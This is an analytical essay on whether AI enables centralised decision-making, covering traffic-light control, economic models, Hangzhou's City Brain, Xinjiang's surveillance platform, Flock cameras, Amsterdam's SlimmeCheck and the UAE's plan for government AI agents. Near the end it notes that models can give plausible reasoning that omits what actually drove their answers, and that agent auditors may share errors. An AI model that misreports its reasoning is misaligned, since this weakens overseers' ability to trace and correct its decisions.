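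Suppose two roads cross, and ten cars can pass on either during one green light. The first road has 12 cars before the junction and 9 after it, so its pressure is 10 × (12 − 9) = 30. The second has 8 before and 1 after, so its pressure is 10 × (8 − 1) = 70. The second road gets the green light, although its queue is shorter, because it has fewer cars after the junction. If the first road were wide enough to let 25 cars through, its pressure would be 75 and it would get the green light instead.

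*Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues, 2012) applies this rule to a road network. Each junction needs a count of cars on adjoining roads, an estimate of how fast they can move and a clock shared with the other junctions, but no forecast of demand or data from across town. A more detailed version by the engineer Pravin Varaiya counts the cars waiting for each turn separately and weights the downstream queues by the share of drivers who usually join each one.

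*Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) sets out a theorem that applies to both versions. A network is stable if the average number of vehicles in it stays below some finite limit, so that queues do not keep growing. If any way of timing the lights could keep the network stable with some capacity to spare, max-pressure control will also keep it stable. For example, if two crossing roads share a junction that can pass 1,800 cars an hour, max-pressure control can serve 1,000 cars an hour on one road and 700 on the other. No method could serve 1,000 and 900, because the total exceeds the junction's capacity.

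The proof shows why the junctions need no coordinator. It tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths. Apart from a bounded amount, the expected change in this sum depends on how much pressure the lights release. If the network has capacity to spare, some mixture of light settings would clear every queue slightly faster than cars join it. The highest-pressure setting releases at least as much pressure as any mixture, so the sum tends to fall whenever queues are long. The total pressure released across the city is the amount released at each junction added together, and one junction's choice does not restrict another's, so the junctions can maximise the total by each maximising its own release.

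A well-designed central timetable could match this throughput, as Levin points out, but its designer would have to know the demand on every road. Max-pressure control adapts without that information. This resembles Hayek's example of the tin market, with queues in place of prices.

The theorem depends on assumptions that real streets violate. The basic versions assume that a road can hold an unlimited queue, average demand and turning proportions stay steady, drivers do not change their routes, and no time is lost when the lights change. Researchers have since proved versions that relax some of these conditions, but Levin writes that it remains unclear whether the guarantee holds in actual traffic.

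Levin, who has worked on max-pressure control, lists 17 comparisons based on realistic simulations, and 14 of them found some improvement over other ways of timing lights. Most of the alternatives were fixed timetables or signals that react to passing cars, so the comparisons give little evidence of how max-pressure control would perform against a good central controller. One study that tested a central controller found that it produced shorter delays than max-pressure control when drivers kept to their routes, and about the same delays when they could change them.

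There is less evidence from real roads. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) reports that nobody had tried max-pressure control on actual traffic signals in the United States, so the researchers connected a real signal controller to simulated traffic. *An experimental study on Max-Pressure traffic controller based on travel time delays* (2025) found that a version of the method did better than signals that react to passing cars, though it used delays instead of the queues in the original theorem.

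A network with sensors everywhere can work without a centre that collects the data or makes each decision, but it may still have a central rule. All the junctions follow the same formula, and whoever wrote it decided that the goal was to move the most traffic.

### Bringing the knowledge to headquarters

Hayek assumed that people could not pass their local knowledge on to a central planner. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, suggested that AI might have changed this, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) have since developed the idea into a formal argument in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI favours central control because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and lets headquarters process much more information at once.

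Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what local people like to eat. They divide the proceeds according to what each contributes. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone if negotiations failed, which strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more reason to make the effort.

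Central ownership has a different advantage, because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. These fractions come from averaging what she adds over every order in which the three parties could join together. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive is also stronger, so central ownership produces more in total. If she could obtain a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent to guarantee this result.

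Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that only the manager can hold the local knowledge. If the café is worthless without that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, and local ownership is always better. Once AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own that too, and the inequality applies again.

The second part of the argument concerns how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. If there are N cafés and it can process K of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

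λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, a λ of about 4.8 is enough for central ownership to do better if headquarters can process 25 of the cafés. If AI lets it process all 100, a λ of about 1.2 is enough. Central ownership may also do better at lower values, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Most of the examples come from retail. In the 1980s a computer system at the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from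 under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today.

These cases show that companies can centralise decisions when sending information becomes cheaper. They are weaker evidence that AI will have the same effect, because the companies used much older technology and large retailers also grew for other reasons, such as their bargaining power over suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in their September 2025 draft that AI "shifts" the best place for control, but in the abstract of the book chapter they wrote, more cautiously, that it "can shift" it.

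AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, Goldfarb observes that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is held at headquarters by people who understand marketing and supply chains, while a manual already describes much of the local work. AI could give a café owner the forecasts and stock control that only a chain could afford before, and she might then leave the chain.

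Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to AI from several competing suppliers. His example is platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers sophisticated tools but leave business decisions to them. The sellers still depend on the platform, much as Eight Sleep's customers depended on its servers. People can make more decisions locally while control over the tools becomes more concentrated, so Goldfarb and his opponents could both be right.

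The café model is also incomplete when applied to a government. In the model, the parties agree at the outset on who will own what, and success is measured by how much they produce together. Citizens rarely negotiate with a ministry in this way, and they may not agree on what it should produce.

### What the records leave out

AI is most useful for recording knowledge that people already show in their actions. For example, a camera can record what a baker does even if she cannot explain how she knows when the dough is ready. *Labor as Capital* describes how firms can record employees' work in detail and turn their expertise into software the firms own.

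Some knowledge leaves no trace in the data. Sales data show what customers bought, but not what else they would have bought if the shop had stocked it. A thermostat can record that a room is at 80°F without recording that a baby is asleep in it. Engineers could add a sensor to detect the baby, but they would be collecting more data from every household to cover one circumstance, and other households would have different circumstances that the sensor would miss.

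Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse on rare cases, for which there is little data, but expect the gap to shrink. That seems plausible for a rare disease, which may look much the same in patients in Lagos and Lima. It is less plausible for a tenant who missed a payment because her brother went into hospital last night. The decisive fact is new and only she knows it, so the centre can't learn it unless it gives her a chance to explain.

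A centre's own decisions can also prevent it from learning. A lender that refuses an applicant doesn't see whether she would have repaid. If another lender approves her and she repays, that shows the refusal was a mistake. But if every lender uses the same model, they will all refuse her and none will discover the mistake. Faster computers can't supply the missing evidence. To find its mistakes, a lender would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

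### People who adapt to the rule

Even a complete record can become misleading once people know how the centre uses it. Suppose a bank discovers that customers with at least £500 in their account on payday usually repay their loans. If it starts lending on that basis, applicants will borrow £500 from a friend for the day, and the balance will no longer show who is likely to repay. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control.

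Soviet factory managers had a similar reason to mislead their planners. Managers who reported a good year could expect a higher target the next year, so they understated how much their factories could produce. OGAS would have sent their figures to Moscow sooner, but it would not have made the managers report more honestly.

Automatic sensors make some kinds of deception harder, which strengthens the case for central control. A manager can understate output in a report much more easily than she can disguise the factory's electricity use. But people also adapt to a system without deceiving anyone. Levin cites work showing that max-pressure control of traffic lights loses its throughput guarantee when drivers change routes in response to the lights, though nobody knows how often this matters in practice.

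The baker may adapt too, by hiding what she knows if she suspects that the camera is there to replace her. Her successors could decide that the skill is not worth learning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to learn skills. A headquarters that relied on recorded expertise would then have less and less new expertise to record.

### Disagreement over aims

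Better data can't settle a dispute about what the system is for. Under the basic max-pressure rule, a car on a quiet side street can wait almost indefinitely while longer queues get the green light. Engineers can guarantee every street a green light in each cycle, but Levin notes that this reduces how much traffic the network can handle. Sensors can measure both effects, but not how many delayed commuters would justify an extra minute's wait on the side street.

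Asking everyone what they want doesn't always produce an answer either. Suppose three districts of equal size have to choose one aim for the city's traffic lights:

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Moving traffic | Short waits on side streets | Time for pedestrians |
| Centre | Short waits on side streets | Time for pedestrians | Moving traffic |
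| South | Time for pedestrians | Moving traffic | Short waits on side streets |

North and South prefer moving traffic over short waits. North and Centre prefer short waits over time for pedestrians. Centre and South prefer time for pedestrians over moving traffic. Whichever aim the city chooses, two of the three districts would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, and it would remain even if a computer knew every resident's preferences perfectly.

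The districts can avoid the problem on their own side streets by setting their lights separately. But on a main road that runs through all three, someone needs the right to choose among the aims, even though each has a majority against it.

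## Which centralised systems exist, and who controls them?

Hangzhou, in eastern China, put its traffic lights under a single system and chose keeping traffic moving as the system's aim. The city began a trial in Xiaoshan district in 2016 with Alibaba Cloud, part of the online retailer Alibaba. Their software, City Brain, analysed video from road cameras together with other city data and adjusted the lights. The rest of Hangzhou adopted it in 2017, and a second version in 2018 covered more than 1,300 traffic lights and thousands of cameras. It could also detect accidents in the footage and alert traffic officers on their phones.

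Accounts of the benefits vary. According to one, traffic in Xiaoshan moved 15 per cent faster. Others give gains of 3 to 5 per cent in early tests, and up to 11 per cent in some areas. These figures could all be correct, since they may describe different roads or weeks. But comparing speeds before and after the trial can't separate the effect of City Brain from that of school holidays or finished roadworks. A fair test would compare its junctions with similar ones that kept their old signals, and with others under max-pressure control. Without the second comparison, a gain might be due to better timing alone rather than to the central computer.

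By September 2019, Alibaba counted 22 Chinese cities with a City Brain, plus Kuala Lumpur in Malaysia. Local governments also used the systems to track pollution, alert the authorities to illegal gatherings and trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Two different releases have been called City Brain 3.0. Alibaba Cloud announced one in June 2020, according to *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020), and Hangzhou's own dates from 2025. *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025), on the city's website, reports that Hangzhou's version started on 31 March with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. But Zhu (2025), writing in a Hangzhou newspaper about ten days later, describes it as something the city plans to develop.

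Zhu writes that the new version of City Brain is meant to be an "urban intelligent entity" that perceives its surroundings, makes autonomous decisions and acts on them. One example is a chatbot that gives advice on sleep, with 17,000 consultations a day and a claimed accuracy of 90 per cent. The city's website also lists a virtual police officer that explains how to register a household, and a system that has issued 2,434 risk alerts about geological surveys. These three systems only inform or advise people. Among the published examples, traffic lights are still the clearest case of City Brain making a decision on its own.

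Outsiders can't easily tell how far Hangzhou's departments share their records. Zhu reports that City Brain monitors 475 indicators of the city's health, but a department can send a weekly total to a dashboard without letting anyone else open its files.

### Thirty departments in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's plans show how much work this kind of sharing takes. In September 2026 its chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would combine government data on public works, the environment, transport and emergencies, according to the Information Services Department's *建設AI城市大腦提升治理* (2026). About 30 government bodies hold relevant data, much of it on separate platforms. In an emergency, their representatives currently gather in a monitoring centre and exchange reports by hand, according to The Standard's *AI recommendations will be human-validated under ‘AI city brain’ system* (2026).

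The first phase will cost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) and should be ready in early 2028. It will connect existing landslide and flood warning systems, and later add emergency-related data from the government's 1823 telephone hotline. Chan Kwok-ki, the chief secretary, expects the whole project to take six to nine years to mature, based on the experience of Shanghai and Hangzhou, according to the Information Services Department's *AI城市大腦首階段料2028年完成* (2026). If he is right, connecting the departments will take much longer than installing the software.

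Soviet ministries defeated OGAS by refusing to give up their data. Hong Kong has tried to avoid this by putting Chan, who outranks the department heads, in charge of a task force that includes the secretaries for security, transport and development. At its first meeting, on 4 December 2026, he told every department to commit full resources to data sharing (The Standard, *Hong Kong convenes high-level task force to launch artificial intelligence city brain*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the departments will comply.

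Chris Tang, the secretary for security, says that people will check the system's recommendations before acting on them, so in a flood it would advise people rather than decide for them. Traffic lights may be an exception, since Chan expects them to adjust automatically.

Officials have also promised to limit the system's uses. Chan said that it was "absolutely not" for monitoring individuals, catching thieves or investigating crime, according to am730's *施政報告2026｜建AI「城市大腦」 司長陳國基澄清：絕非用作個人監控或捉賊* (2026). Yet Lee's announcement included everyday public-order management in the first phase, and Chan has named security among the system's eventual purposes. These statements are compatible, because police can manage a crowd without identifying anyone in it. Tang also said that the platform would collect no new outside data, while Chan said that the government would consider inviting private organisations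 to join after it had connected its own departments. These are the intentions of current officials, and a later government could drop the limits without installing new sensors.

### Simple rules in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in China's far west, the authorities built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform mainly to monitor individuals. It collects data on everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate. Its main targets are the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims who live there. The regional police manage the platform, and a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplies it.

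Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The team could read the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but it had no password and did not connect to the central servers. The analysis therefore shows what the November 2017 version required officials to collect and report, but reveals much less about how the central software handled that information.

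The platform collects data from cameras, some with face recognition, from checkpoints, and from devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data on electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials add information that the sensors miss. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to people's homes, where they ask about such things as religious practice and relatives abroad. The platform links all of this to each person's national identity number.

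The rules Human Rights Watch found in the app are much simpler than the data collection. Many have the form "if A, then B". For example, if a woman fills up her brother's car, the platform finds that she isn't the registered owner and alerts a nearby official. The official questions her, picks a reason from a drop-down menu and records whether the case seems suspicious enough to refer to the police. Other rules flag people who use more electricity than normal, stay abroad "for too long" or have a phone that the platform can no longer locate. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

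Rules like these can wrongly flag a very large number of people. If one rule wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 13 million people, officials have 130,000 people to question. Ten such rules with independent errors would wrongly flag about 9.6 per cent of people at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or more than 1.2 million. The real error rates are unknown, but collecting more kinds of data makes the problem worse because each new kind allows another rule.

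The platform also helps to carry out decisions. Checkpoints receive its warnings in real time and together form what Human Rights Watch calls virtual fences, which restrict some people to their home district and keep others out of public places. Human Rights Watch (2019) spoke to a man who set off an orange alarm as he entered a shopping centre a week after his release from detention. The police took him to a station, agreed that staying at home would be better and told him to avoid public places.

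Officials decide whom to detain in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch (2020) examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all of whom the platform had apparently flagged. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not allege that any of those people had committed or planned violence. Administrative officials, including police officers, made these decisions, apparently without involving prosecutors or courts, and the detainees had no right to a lawyer.

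The list came from an anonymous source, which limits what outsiders can verify. But Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two experts on the region judged it authentic.

The platform did not always receive reliable information, according to an official who spoke to Human Rights Watch. At first, the official said, the police took away anyone whom officials marked as suspicious. Later, officials had more checks than they could carry out properly, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The centre therefore received complete forms with unreliable contents, much as Soviet planners did from factory managers. The app scored officials on their tasks and logged their location when they reported, but it could not check whether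 the answers were true.

The same official said that local offices had arrest quotas and met them by detaining people almost at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours. Detention on this scale did not depend on accurate software. The platform helped the authorities find and track people, but the quotas came from a political campaign that could also use much cruder methods.

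The platform still comes closer than any other system described here to meeting the tests for a central decision-maker. Its data covers most areas of life under one identity number, and police across the region apply its rules and act on the results. Checkpoints make it hard for people to leave. Agencies have also used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region.

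### Faces in the Moscow metro

Police can come to use a system that was introduced for another purpose. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, the face-recognition system in Moscow's metro, as a payment service that the city introduced to modernise fares. Citing the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, they report that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. People who had protested before also said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

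Calling Sfera a payment service can be misleading. Passengers can choose whether to pay with their face, but refusing doesn't help them if cameras compare everyone who passes with a police list. The detentions suggest that Moscow's cameras did something like this.

Sfera also uses records from public services, local administration and passport databases. In 2021 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Moscow authorities had promised that the police would not receive the data of people who used the city's website. Whether or not they kept this promise, Russian law gives passengers little protection from the police. A 2022 law restricts how organisations may store and transfer biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan), but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

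Sfera passes fewer of the five tests than the Xinjiang platform. It connects travel with official records and can lead to an arrest, but the evidence does not show that it sets rules for work, housing or health care. Its power comes from operating in the metro, which millions of people use, many of them with no practical alternative.

### Many owners, one search

In the United States, Flock Safety has built a large surveillance network that no government owns. The company sells cameras that read licence plates to police departments, businesses and the homeowners' associations that run many housing developments. Sania and colleagues report that Flock operates in more than 6,000 cities. Each customer owns the data from its cameras but can share it across the network.

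A single camera reveals little, perhaps only that a car passed a school at 8:10. If police can search the cameras of five towns at once, they may be able to reconstruct the driver's whole journey, including a visit to a clinic or a political meeting. The towns can make this possible without collecting more data, by letting one another search what they already have.

The searches can go far beyond what a town bought its cameras for. In 2025 Joseph Cox and Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that a Texas police officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. A few states limit how police may share licence-plate data, but federal agencies can get round those limits by informally asking a local officer for the results. The news organisation CalMatters reported that year that Californian police were illegally sharing such data with federal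 immigration agencies.

Police officers who search the network must record a reason. Sania and colleagues found reports that these reasons were often too vague for an auditor to tell whether a search was proper. They write that Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Private customers receive no legal or ethical training, although their cameras may record a neighbour's every trip.

The network can also spread mistakes. Flock's cameras compare plates with lists from state and national databases, including one run by the FBI, and reports over many years have found police databases out of date. If a man recovers his stolen car but nobody removes it from the list, every town whose cameras use that list may treat him as a thief.

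It is harder to say who controls Flock's network than who controls the platform in Xinjiang. No single authority decides whom to stop, and a town can cancel its contract, though that removes only a few cameras and the rest of the network keeps working. But Flock designs the software that everyone uses to search the network, so it has some of the power that Schneier feared an agency would have if it supplied all the assistants in an industry. A driver who objected to the network would have to persuade thousands of separate camera owners, most of whom she could not identify.

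### Joining federal databases

The US government is instead trying to connect records it already holds. On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required the heads of federal agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to let agencies share and combine them. It was also meant to give the federal government access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by outside contractors.

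The order does not itself create a single database, and it applies only as far as the law allows. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose someone's record without their written consent. Congress passed it after years of argument, including over a proposal for a national data centre. But the Act has many exceptions, including one for staff who need a record to do their job and another for "routine uses" an agency has announced in advance. Much of the litigation is about how broadly these exceptions apply.

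Courts have disagreed about who in government may see personal records. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred the Department of Government Efficiency, a team Trump created to cut spending, from most personal records at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions. In June the Supreme Court let the team have access while the case continued. In August a judge in California temporarily stopped the health department from giving immigration officials 20 states' data on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In December he let the officials have some basic details, such as addresses.

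The tax service also gave immigration officials about 47,000 addresses in response to a request covering some 1.28 million people. In May 2025, a judge in Washington had refused to block the agreement under which the addresses were shared. In November, another judge of the same court suspended the policy after finding that the tax service had broken the law.

All of these were interim rulings, which appeals can overturn, and each concerned one agency's records. Lawsuits tend to be this narrow because someone has to show how a particular disclosure harms them. The greater danger may come from combining records. One judge can reasonably find an exchange of addresses harmless, and another can reasonably find the same of a list of benefits, but an official with both could learn where to find a family and when it last saw a doctor.

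The US Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a service that lets public bodies check someone's immigration status. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records so that states could upload voter lists and check citizenship in bulk. Those records can be out of date for people who became citizens after getting their Social Security number, so an old entry could lead a state to question a citizen's right to vote. The states still decide what to do with the results, so the federal government has centralised the evidence more than the decision.

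A president who can choose the officials with access to every agency's files gets much of the benefit of a central database without building one. But unlike the authorities in Xinjiang, he has to defend that access in court, where he has sometimes lost.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

Amsterdam is a rare case of a government withdrawing such a system. Its department for work and welfare built SlimmeCheck ("smart check") to select possibly fraudulent benefit applications for a closer look. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that scores each factor separately and adds up the results, so staff could see how much each factor had raised an applicant's score.

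This made the model easier to inspect but didn't make it fair. Sania and colleagues report that, in tests before the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens and people with non-Western nationalities. A model can do this even if nationality isn't one of its inputs, because other facts about a household may be associated with nationality. The city went on to run a pilot and publish the results, then ended the project, citing evidence that SlimmeCheck performed worse than the existing method without the model.

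Several things made it easier for Amsterdam to stop using the system. The city had built it in-house, so it had the data and could test the system without a supplier's permission. It had also kept the old method, so it could compare the model with that method and return to it. And it stopped at the pilot stage, before other departments depended on the scores. A city that had bought a finished product and dismissed its caseworkers would have found it much harder to stop, even with the same test results.

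### Who holds the switch

The systems differ most in how many separate parties have power over them. The table's last column is partly inferred from ownership and legal authority, because operators rarely publish who is allowed to shut a system down.

| System | Source of the data | Holds the data | Sets the rule | Acts on the result | Can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Brain, Hangzhou | City cameras and traffic data | City departments, using Alibaba's technology | City government | Traffic lights and officers | City government |
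| AI City Brain, Hong Kong (planned) | Departments' flood, landslide and traffic systems | Government cloud | Task force under the chief secretary | Emergency staff and traffic lights | Hong Kong government |
| Xinjiang platform | Cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits | Regional police | Xinjiang authorities | Police, checkpoints and local officials | Xinjiang authorities or Beijing |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro cameras and official records | Moscow authorities | Moscow authorities and police | Police | Moscow or federal authorities |
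| Flock Safety | Cameras of police, firms and residents | Each customer, through Flock's network | Each customer, within Flock's software | Mostly police | Customers for their cameras, Flock for the network |
| US federal data links | Federal and state records | Individual agencies | President and agency heads, within the law | Federal agencies and states | President or Congress, and courts in part |
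| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Benefit applications | City welfare department | City welfare department | City staff | City government, which did so |

Sania and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such systems, covering the Xinjiang platform, Sfera, Flock, SlimmeCheck, British police vans with live face recognition, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. For each, they collected public evidence on ten stages of its life, from the first idea through procurement, testing and oversight to its present state. They also looked for features that support six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or arresting people before they have done anything.

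They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected significant differences. Police in Britain, Russia, China and the United States, for example, all used systems that drew on a wide range of databases. The combination of features did vary, which the paper attributes to the different ways centralised and fragmented systems escape control. A powerful executive can exempt its own system from oversight, as Russia's biometric law does for the police. In a fragmented network, each participant can hold another responsible. Flock's customers own the data, the police run the searches and the company supplies the software, so a victim of misuse may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility.

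The second half of this explanation is plausible but rests almost entirely on Flock. The explanation also does not show which arrangement is worse, because the paper records whether a feature is present without measuring how much harm it does. "Widespread data integration" covers both a British van used to look for suspects and a platform that has helped to send people to camps, so finding the same feature in two countries does not show that their citizens face similar risks.

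The choice of cases adds to the difficulty. Sania and colleagues selected systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English, and gathered most of their sources in about a month in the summer of 2025. They were unlikely to find a system that works quietly and fairly this way. They also did not study what might reduce the harm, such as courts, a free press or strict limits on how long data may be kept. They acknowledge this and leave it for later research, but these safeguards may explain much of the difference between Amsterdam and Xinjiang.

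SlimmeCheck also shows that central control can make a system easier to stop. One city government had the authority to end it, and journalists and outside evaluators could examine the evidence. Xinjiang's authorities have at least as much control over their platform and could presumably shut it down as quickly, but no court, newspaper or election there can make them. Courts and voters can put pressure on the customers of Flock's network, but closing the network that way would require thousands of towns, firms and housing associations to each give up their cameras.

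## Could AI agents centralise decisions without anyone planning it?

A government can centralise decisions without installing cameras or joining databases. If every ministry gives its routine work to AI agents from the same few suppliers, much of the power over decisions could collect in one place, even if each ministry only wanted to clear its backlog. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is introducing agents under a central plan, which makes it easier to see which effects come from planning and which would happen anyway.

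### Half a government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the country would move half of its federal government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years. The aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the state news agency WAM's report *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they make the change. On the same day the Cabinet approved a policy of collecting people's data once and sharing it between public bodies.

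The wording of the target has since softened. The strategy the Cabinet approved in November refers to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An agent that prepares a file for an official would meet this version of the target, but would hardly count as autonomous decision-making. The project's Arabic name, which The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) translates as "assistive AI", adds to the uncertainty.

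The result also depends on whether the government counts services or transactions. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services in a year, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). If the government counts services, it needs agents in 817 of them to reach 50 per cent, and could start with those that few people use. If it counts transactions, a few dozen popular services might be enough. Neither count would measure how often agents decided alone rather than only making recommendations. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant "AI-assisted or AI-enabled services". He expected problems of trust and accountability to hold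 back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Another of the strategy's targets is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. An office that already gets more than 53 per cent of its cases right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, because its accuracy would then exceed 100 per cent. The target may mean removing nine errors in ten, but a ministry can't measure that unless it knows how many errors it makes now.

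### One platform for every ministry

Along with the strategy, the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. Ministries will use a single gateway to look up approved suppliers and see how other ministries use AI. FedAI will also simplify purchasing and host open-source models on nationally controlled servers, according to Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. إعلان الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة الذكاء المساعد*. The platform is needed partly because civil servants have been using online AI tools without any rules, and WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* presents FedAI as a governed alternative.

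Seventeen partners joined in November, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Oracle. Not all of them are independent of each other. Core42 and Presight, for example, belong to the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, which is also a partner.

The ministries keep a good deal of authority. Each minister heads a team that sets targets and chooses how to measure progress, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Ministries can also pick whichever approved tools suit them. FedAI therefore centralises the tools far more than the decision rights. For example, the interior ministry would still decide who gets a passport, but whoever runs the gateway would decide which models the ministry could use. Replacing one widely used model with another could change decisions in many ministries on the same day, even if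 no one changed a rule.

From March 2027, people outside the government will also have a single point of access, an assistant called Mira, to which every federal body must connect its services. It will deal first with work permits, passports, health care and education. People should then not have to work out which ministry they need. But if Mira passes on a summary of what someone has told it, any misunderstanding in that summary could be repeated from one ministry to the next.

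### "Human leads, AI enables"

Officials say people will remain in charge. The guiding principle of an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). But The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as letting the technology manage government processes "with little human intervention". Both could be true if people choose the goals and agents do nearly everything else.

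Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave more specific limits in October. Officials had reviewed all government services and found that about 70 per cent could tolerate some AI, while mistakes in the other 30 per cent would be too risky. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that his "red line" is that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. He considers tasks such as renewing a passport low-risk.

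Keeping to this line will be hard. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the first agents already help with tax auditing, and a mistaken audit can ruin a small business. Most of the UAE's residents are foreign citizens, and many of them cannot work there without one of the permits that Mira will handle. The agents in these services might only prepare files for an official, in which case the livelihood rule depends on how well the official checks them.

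Al Olama also described a "control tower" to which every federal agent must connect. It logs each agent's actions and "thoughts", and both people and other agents audit the logs. In April, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian digital minister, had called the plan "reckless". One of their objections was that an agent works in steps that each build on the last, so by the time anyone notices the harm, its cause may be impossible to trace. The audited logs partly address this objection.

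A full log should make decisions easier to trace, but a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached an answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models can give plausible explanations that omit what influenced their answers. Using agents as auditors adds a weakness, because agents that appear separate may share a model and its systematic errors, as Törnberg points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026).

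Ramos and Stojmenova Duh raise other objections that keeping a log doesn't resolve. A caseworker's mistake harms one person, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The person affected then has to prove that the system was wrong, even though the state should have to justify its decision. Their evidence comes from automated welfare systems in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. None of those systems was an AI agent, and each belonged to a single agency, so they are better evidence of what happens when governments automate carelessly than of what agents will do.

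They also object to judging ministries by their speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric". This seems to me their most practical criticism, because a minister under pressure to move fast has a reason to classify a borderline service as low-risk. The targets WAM lists for the November strategy cover speed, accuracy, staff training and secure hosting, but not how quickly a ministry corrects a wrong decision.

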